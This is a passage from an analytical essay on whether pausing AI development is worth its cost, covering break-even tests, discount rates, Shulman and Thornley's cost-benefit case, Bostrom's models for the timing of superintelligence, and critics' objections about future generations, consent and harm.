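Two adjustments raise the threshold. If a pause delays medicine and 600,000 more people die worldwide as a result, the average person's risk of death rises by about 0.007 percentage points, so the pause has to reduce the risk from AI by that much more. The test also assumes that the catastrophe kills everyone. If it would kill only half of all people, the pause has to lower the chance of catastrophe by twice as much.

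### Paying for safety and giving up growth

Jones's spending model assumes that AI development goes ahead and that people pay for safety out of income that grows at the same rate however much they spend. A pause slows that growth, so it differs from safety spending even when the two cost the same.

A government can fund the best safety research projects first and stop when the results no longer justify the money. A pause only gives that research more time, so the funding and the pause each make the other more valuable. In Gan's scenario, giving safety researchers the chips that capability research was using raises the benefit of a pause's first month from about three percentage points to about seven.

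Spending on safety research also faces limits that a pause doesn't. The economist Danial Lashkari, discussing the paper at a 2025 National Bureau of Economic Research conference, put AI investment at about 1% of US GDP and American spending on climate change at 0.6% to 1.2% (*Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*). A safety budget of 15.8% of GDP would be many times larger than either, and there aren't enough trained researchers to use it well.

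Before choosing a pause, a government should ask whether research alone could achieve as much for less. At Shulman and Thornley's minimum rate of return, lowering the risk by one percentage point through research would cost $4 trillion. A year's pause would cost $3.4 trillion if AI adds one point to growth. But the research figure assumes that each $400 billion lowers the risk by the same amount, and the tenth would almost certainly achieve less than the first.

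Efforts to reduce AI risk and efforts to slow AI development overlap. Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing AI risk would also affect how fast AI develops, and slides Jones presented in August 2025 list "slow down and invest in safety research" as one possible strategy.

### From small risks to everyone dying at once

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from people's choices about risks of perhaps one in 10,000. People may not be willing to pay 100 times as much to avoid a risk of one in 100, because each payment leaves them poorer and makes the next one a greater sacrifice. Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020) allowed for this in *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths* and calculated that people should be willing to give up 28% of a year's consumption to avoid a mortality rate of 0.44%, and 41% to avoid one of 0.81%. If willingness to pay rose in proportion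 to the risk, the second figure would be 52%. *Euthanizing the value of a statistical life* argues more generally that a single figure misleads when people's willingness to pay depends on the size of the risk.

The problem is severe for the largest estimates of what a pause could do. Multiplying a 35-percentage-point reduction by $10 million gives $3.5 million per person, or 39 years' income, which hardly anybody could pay. Utility models handle reductions of that size better. The break-even test, however, only requires valuing the smallest reduction that would justify the cost. For a cost of $4,500 per person, that reduction is 0.045 percentage points, about a tenth of the smaller risk that Hall and colleagues studied. Multiplying by $10 million is still a reasonable approximation there, because $4,500 is only 5% of a year's income.

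Countries also value lives differently. Lashkari cites estimates that the value of a statistical life rises by 0.5% to 1% when income rises by 1%. Consider a country with a tenth of US income, where a pause costs 5% of income, or $450 per person. If the increase is 1%, a life there is valued at $1 million and the break-even point is 0.045 points, the same as in the US. If it is 0.5%, a life is valued at about $3.2 million and the break-even point is only 0.014 points. These figures can help a government decide whether a treaty is worth the cost to its own people, but they are a poor way for negotiators to decide whose lives matter, because one American would count as much as several people in a poor country.

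The same estimates conflict with Jones's main case, which uses a γ of 2. Lashkari calculates that they imply a γ of about 0.3 to 0.8. With a γ that low, the planner in Jones's earlier growth model would accept much greater danger for faster growth. A γ of 2 also has an odd implication in that earlier model, where life would be worse than death for anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the US average, or about $6,000 a year. But a low γ is odd too, because it makes infinite consumption worth almost any risk.

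Lashkari also asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of every individual. The value of a statistical life covers only what people would pay to protect themselves. It leaves out their children's children and anything else they hope will outlast them, so it is probably too low for extinction. The method is also of little use for AI catastrophes that might kill nobody. Lashkari's examples are mass unemployment, extreme concentration of power and the loss of fulfilment through work. The AI Futures Project's 75% is a chance of losing control to AI, which might or might not kill people, so it can't be used directly in the break-even test.

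Lashkari also asks how to decide when nobody knows the probabilities. Suppose a government gives a 5% chance to a theory that a pause would remove 0.5 points of risk, and a 95% chance to a theory that AI is safe. On average, the pause removes 0.025 points, which doesn't justify a cost of $4,500. A government that judges each option by its worst plausible outcome would pause anyway, because the worst outcome is going ahead when the first theory is true. But that government would also have to consider the theory that a pause lets a secret project take the lead, and might then decide not to pause.

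### Discounting when people expect to be rich

A pause's costs and benefits arrive at different times, and the usual way to compare them is the Ramsey rule, named after the economist and philosopher Frank Ramsey. It sets the discount rate at

r = ρ + γ × g

Here ρ is pure time preference, the extra weight people give to the present just because it comes first. The second term multiplies the growth rate of consumption, g, by γ, because an extra dollar matters less to people who will be richer when they get it. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) uses the rule to show how AI could affect interest rates. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, growth of 30% a year would imply a rate of 31%.

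The table keeps ρ at 1%.

| | 2% growth | 10% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate if γ is 1 | 3% | 11% |
| Value today of $100 in 30 years | $41 | $4.40 |
| Discount rate if γ is 2 | 5% | 21% |
| Value today of $100 in 30 years | $23 | $0.33 |

The discount rate greatly changes the most alarming estimate of what a year's delay would cost. If AI permanently raises growth from 2% to 10%, the delay costs a $30 trillion economy $395 trillion over 30 years, and a pause would have to lower the risk of death by almost 12 percentage points to be worth it. Discounting at 3% reduces the loss to about $212 trillion, but 3% is the rate for an economy that grows by 2%. At a discount rate of 11%, the loss is $57 trillion and the break-even reduction in risk is 1.7 percentage points. At 21%, the loss is $21 trillion and the break-even reduction is 0.6 points.

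Optimism about growth therefore raises the estimated cost of a pause by less than it first appears to. If γ is 1, losing 7% of income is equally bad for rich and poor societies, so the loss still matters in every later year. If γ is 2, the loss matters less as people get richer.

Growth doesn't reduce the value of lives in the same way, because a year of life is worth at least as much to a rich person as to a poor one. Analysts counting lives should therefore leave out the growth term and discount only at ρ. This lower rate gives more weight both to the lives saved by avoiding a catastrophe in 2040 and to the lives lost if a pause delays a cure.

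US agencies use fixed rates instead, and those rates have become political. The Biden administration replaced the 3% and 7% rates with a single rate of 2% in 2023, and President Trump then ordered a return to the earlier rules (EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*). The White House office that reviews regulations now uses 7% to compare the costs of rules that take effect in different years (OIRA's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*). A benefit of $1 trillion in ten years is worth $820 billion today at 2% and $508 billion at 7%.

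The Ramsey rule also has exceptions. Chow and colleagues mention that an extra dollar could stay valuable however rich people get if growth keeps bringing new goods they badly want. If most of the gains go to a few owners of AI companies, an extra dollar also stays valuable to everyone else. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper that models growth jumping from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. People in that model differ from one another, and many presumably save more because they fear missing out on the boom.

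Extinction risk also raises the discount rate. A 1% yearly chance of extinction has about the same effect as adding one percentage point to ρ, because people may not be there to enjoy what they save. An analyst who makes this adjustment has to lower ρ when evaluating a pause that makes extinction less likely, or the calculation will miss part of the pause's benefit.

### Shulman and Thornley's case for people alive today

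Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending far more on preventing catastrophes, so governments don't need to appeal to the enormous number of people who might live in the future, as philosophers who worry about extinction often do.

They start from estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord for the next 100 years: a 10% risk from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war. Together these give a risk of about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if spread evenly. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion of the world's 9 billion people. The average American therefore has about a 1% chance of dying in one during the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

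A reduction of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of such a catastrophe would save 181,500 American lives on average. Shulman and Thornley value each life at only $7 million, which gives a total benefit of $1.27 trillion. They assume that the government pays the whole $400 billion immediately and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounted at 7%, the benefit is still worth $646 billion. About 80% of it, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. With their preferred assumptions (a reduction of 0.5 points, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

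Their package doesn't include a pause, which would cost more. If AI adds one percentage point to growth, a year's pause would cost about $10,000 per American, compared with $1,200 for the package. Under their cautious assumptions, the pause would have to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by about 0.5 percentage points to be worth its cost, five times the threshold in the simpler test.

International agreement makes expensive measures easier to justify. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. It would cost the US more than the US alone would gain, but if a group of countries split the cost, each could gain more than it paid. The cost of a pause is harder to share, since each country loses its own growth and the losses are uneven.

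### When future people count

Even a small concern for future people makes a pause easier to justify. In one scenario, Jones gives weight to one future generation as large as today's population, whose members each have twice as much life ahead of them as the average American. This triples the value of survival and raises the recommended spending in the main case from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. The same tripling lowers the break-even point for a pause that costs 5% of income from 0.045 to 0.015 percentage points. If future people counted 100 times as much as everyone alive today, the break-even point would fall below 0.0005 percentage points.

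Shulman and Thornley think governments shouldn't set policy as if the loss of all future generations were overwhelmingly bad. Such a policy would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, including paying researchers to abandon slightly dangerous technologies and cutting pensions and medical care, and they doubt that a democracy would keep it. They would instead count whatever citizens are willing to pay for future generations. If that were $5 a year per American, the total would be $1.65 billion a year, which they think could fund extensive refuges where survivors of a catastrophe could start again.

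They also expect the more extreme policy to add little safety, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis would already fund the most effective measures. That is less clear for a long pause, which might be very effective but too expensive to pass an ordinary cost-benefit test.

Giving future people more weight doesn't always favour a pause. If the economy eventually catches up, they lose almost nothing from the delay, so a pause affects them mainly by making extinction more or less likely. Giving them more weight would therefore make a pause look disastrous if the treaty collapsed and set off a faster, more careless race.

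## Nick Bostrom's calculation for people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks when superintelligence should arrive if only the interests of people already alive matter. In most of the cases he considers, it should arrive within a few years, even if there is a substantial chance that it kills everyone. He argues that without superintelligence everyone alive today will die anyway, and about 170,000 people die every day.

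Philosophers call this a person-affecting view. It holds that human extinction is bad because of what it does to people who exist, and that the loss of later generations doesn't make it worse. Bostrom wants to know what the view implies. He doesn't argue that it is correct, but he thinks it may be part of a more plausible view.

Bostrom is better known for *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which gives future people enormous weight. He estimated that every second's delay in settling the nearby galaxies loses more than ten trillion potential human lives. He still concluded that utilitarians who count future lives should always choose safety over speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of decades would lose only a tiny share of those potential lives, while extinction would lose all of them. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million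 years. He added that those who count only existing people would have to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age first, as the 2026 paper does.

### Forty years or 1,400

The average person has about 40 years left to live. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If launching superintelligence has a chance x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

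(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who will die of it without an operation, but may die from the operation itself.

The limit is high because Bostrom assumes a large medical benefit. Jones's planner accepted a risk of about 25% in return for halving the death rate, while Bostrom assumes superintelligence would cut the death rate 35-fold. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33%.

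### Waiting for safer AI

A patient can also wait for a better surgeon. In the next model, safety research lowers the risk by a fixed percentage each year, but people keep dying in the meantime. Rearranging Bostrom's formula shows that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (2.5%), m₁ is the rate after launch (0.07%), and r is the rate at which research lowers the risk.

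Suppose research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. When the risk is 50%, another year of research lowers it by about five percentage points. Each person has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, but the launch would have saved them only half the time, so the loss from waiting is about 1.25 points and waiting is clearly worthwhile. Once the risk has fallen to 19%, the gain and loss from waiting another year are both about two points, and it's time to launch.

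| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Best wait if risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In Bostrom's model, the longest waits are warranted when the starting risk is high and research reduces it at a moderate rate. Waiting is pointless if research is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast. Gan assumes that a month of research removes 8.3% of the remaining risk, which amounts to about 65% a year. On that assumption, someone starting from a 75% risk should wait a little over three years.

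However, the model overstates how many people would die during a short wait. It assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, or about 200 million. The real number is about 62 million, or 0.75%, because most people alive today are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now. With realistic death rates, the same formula favors launching once the risk falls to 6% or 7%, instead of 19%. A starting risk of 20% then justifies waiting about ten years instead of eight months.

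### Discounting, better lives and the value of extra years

Bostrom then adds three refinements cumulatively. The second column below applies his assumptions to the choice between launching now and never launching. The other columns give his best waiting times.

| What the model includes | Highest risk worth taking, now or never | Best wait: 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 80% risk, falling 1% a year |
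|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years |
| Discounting at 3% | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 76 years |
| Life also becomes twice as good | 72% | None | 6.7 years | 27 years |
| Extra years also lose value | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 32 years |

Discounting future years makes the biggest difference. At 3% a year, an expected 40 years of life is worth about 18 years today, and an expected 1,400 is worth about 33. Superintelligence then less than doubles the value of a person's remaining life, so the acceptable risk falls by more than half. The 3% reflects only impatience, because the model accounts separately for the chance of dying.

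A better life after the launch is a reason to launch sooner, but only up to a point. If research lowers the risk by 10% a year, even an infinitely good future wouldn't justify an immediate launch at a risk above 34%, because waiting would make people more likely to reach that future. Better lives can also reverse the effect of discounting the future more heavily. With a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the best wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years if life only gets longer, but shortens it from 7.7 to 5.7 years if life also gets twice as good.

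The last refinement accounts for most people valuing their next ten years more than ten years in the distant future. Bostrom points out that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die immediately. But his main setting, taken from health economics, is only slightly more cautious. It implies that people would accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining quality-adjusted years. A more cautious setting would lengthen the waits.

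### The old, the sick and the poor

The best launch date differs from person to person. By Bostrom's formula, with a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, someone who expects to live ten more years should want to launch after about four months, while someone who expects to live 60 more should want to wait almost 13 years. People with miserable lives also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one.

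Many moral theories give extra weight to the worst off, an approach philosophers call prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that prioritarianism favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor would gain most from one. He finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

Some might argue that the young deserve priority because anyone who reaches 70 has had a full life, which would favour a considerably later launch. Bostrom thinks people find this idea plausible mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence could cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

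### A short pause at the end

Bostrom expects a burst of progress in safety research once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, followed by diminishing returns. Before AGI exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess what will carry over. Afterwards, they can test AGI itself and use it to speed up their own work.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI exists but nobody has released it widely, and releasing it might kill everyone. Research lowers that risk at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 3.6 months, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that and 2% from then on. Almost half of the risk is gone after 1.3 years, and the next five years remove less than a quarter of what remains. The best pause before release is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5%, 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80%. A risk that starts at 50% is still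 26% after the pause.

Suppose instead that AGI is five years away, the risk is 20%, and research before then lowers it by only 5% a year. If developers could build AGI immediately, they should do so and then pause for 1.3 years before launching it, a policy Bostrom summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The launch would come more than four years sooner than if AGI took five years to build.

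Bostrom also considers safety tests that developers repeat as the system improves. Developers then need a rule for deciding when to launch based on the results, instead of a fixed launch date. The launch comes sooner after good results and later after bad ones, so testing shortens the average wait in some scenarios and lengthens it in others.

On this view, a pause in 2027 would probably come too early, and the pause in *AI 2040*, at the level of top human experts, would be better timed. But the burst of progress is an assumption, and Gan found that a similar assumption made a late pause only slightly better than an early one. Someone would also have to be able to stop at the right moment. Bostrom estimates that the leading developer is only a few months ahead, which is shorter than many of the pauses he recommends.

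### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. Regulators may demand paperwork that doesn't improve safety. Development may move to secret projects or to less careful countries, or into the military if governments exempt national security. A resulting recession could make people more hostile to one another. Unused chips and better algorithms could make progress explosive when the pause ends.

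The risks depend on who imposes the pause. A leading company that pauses to work on safety has to resume when a rival catches up, so its pause can't last forever. A global ban avoids secret military races if inspections work, but development couldn't continue anywhere, and the ban might become permanent or require a dangerous amount of state control. Bostrom is more favourable to a limited agreement in which the US and China suspend large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors verify that they have stopped.

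Bostrom also explains how a temporary ban might never end. If the people in charge are always healthy and middle-aged, they can wait another decade at little risk to themselves. By the end of it, a new group has replaced them and can do the same.

Bostrom doesn't assign a probability to any of these outcomes, so the list can't show that a pause would do more harm than good. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

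### A 97% risk and the death of 97% of people

One commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that the simple model can't distinguish between two very different choices, because life expectancy is the same in both. In the first, superintelligence has a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years. In the second, it certainly kills 97% of people and gives the rest 1,400 years. Most people would find the second monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's future should think the first is worse, because it would probably leave nobody alive.

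Bostrom replied that 97% is only the point at which launching stops raising life expectancy, and that the simple model isn't meant to show that such a risk is acceptable. However, the paper's table of these limits is headed "Acceptable AI-risk". His later models take more into account. He also thought that killing a random part of the population might be morally different from allowing technology to advance, and that the killing would make the lives of the survivors and the dead extremely unequal.

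These replies answer only part of the objection. The later models still treat a chance of everyone dying like the certain death of the same share of people, though at lower percentages. For example, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch under these models is when it reaches 32%. And launching superintelligence is something people do, so it isn't obviously a case of allowing harm rather than causing it.

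### Longer lives without superintelligence

Ordinary medicine could also reduce the number of lives lost by waiting. Bostrom calculates that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, a 50-year delay for safety research would lose about as many lives as a delay of less than ten years would now. In the scenario where AGI already exists and the risk starts at 50%, cutting the death rate to 0.07% before the launch lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to almost 15 with a discount rate of 1.5%.

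Critics complained that Bostrom shows how much a breakthrough on ageing would matter but never estimates how likely it is. In his main tables, he in effect assumes that it won't happen. Bostrom answered that progress on ageing has been slow so far. He agreed that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, and saw this as another reason to pause late, when that AI would be available.

### Children, humanity and consent

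In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that existing people want more than long and pleasant lives, since they also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch, while concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one. He accepted that the wish for humanity to survive needs a separate analysis, which he has not done.

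Commenters disagreed about how strong that wish is. One pointed to falling birth rates and to a survey in which people, asked in the simplest way, didn't rate extinction as uniquely bad. Another pointed to climate policy and to plans for storing nuclear waste over centuries. Bostrom thought governments come closer to serving only current citizens than to counting everyone who might ever live. That is probably true, but the model makes the stronger assumption that people don't care at all whether anyone comes after them.

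The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the biggest influences on his views about AI, attacks the paper in *Full speed ahead!*. He says most people would think it mad to be asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström also fears that politicians will take the calculations literally while Bostrom disowns the conclusion by pointing to his stated assumptions.

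Bostrom answered a similar complaint from Kulveit by saying that patients decide for themselves whether to have surgery but still benefit from knowing the odds. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't answer the worry about consent, since a handful of companies could launch superintelligence without asking anybody. Consent also matters for a long ban, because some people who are dying would choose the risk if they could.

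### Harm or a withheld benefit

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, welcomed the paper and argued that a pause would gravely harm billions of people by delaying medical progress. He said that if someone stops the development of a cure and he dies of cancer as a result, that person has harmed him.

Others replied that a pause would only withhold a benefit. A cancer patient can sue the factory whose pollution caused the disease, but not a scientist who retired a year before she would have found the cure. Barnett answered that a pause is more like holding a gun to a surgeon's head, because the government would use force to stop people who want to help. One critic responded that force doesn't determine whether someone is harmed. A surgeon who walks out mid-operation harms the patient without using force. If someone forces a scientist to retire, the scientist is a victim,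 but the people who might have used her discoveries are not, because patients have no right to research that nobody has done yet.

Whether a pause harms people or only fails to help them doesn't change how many die for lack of a cure, but it does affect the burden of proof, because people usually demand better reasons for harming someone than for failing to help. If Barnett is right that a pause counts as harm, its supporters have to meet that higher standard. So does anyone who wants to launch a system that might kill people who never agreed to the risk, since killing them would be harm in the ordinary sense. Barnett accepts that his case for speed depends largely on the risk being low.

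### When future people count

A little concern for future generations justifies a much longer wait. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, people with purely selfish motives should launch after 9.4 years, when the risk is 19%. If they would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations, they could wait almost 20 years, and the risk would fall to about 6%.

The table extends Bostrom's model to give future people explicit weight. It assumes the world faces a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes until a successful launch ends that risk. In the third column, humanity's survival is worth as much as 1,400 years of life for everyone alive today.

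| Starting risk, falling 10% a year | Best wait if only existing people count | If humanity's survival counts equally | If only humanity's survival counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 months | 7 years | 29 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 16 years | 38 years |

The last column is close to the position of *Astronomical Waste*, where future lives are so numerous that existing people hardly affect the total. The launch then has to wait 38 years, until the risk is below 1%. At the model's death rate, about three-fifths of the people alive today would die in that time.

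Such long waits make sense only if research keeps lowering the risk for decades. If research cut the remaining risk by only 2% a year, as in the last stage of Bostrom's phased model, waiting would stop being worthwhile once the risk fell to about 5%, even for someone who cared only about humanity's survival. Below that level, the other dangers would add more risk each year than the research removed.
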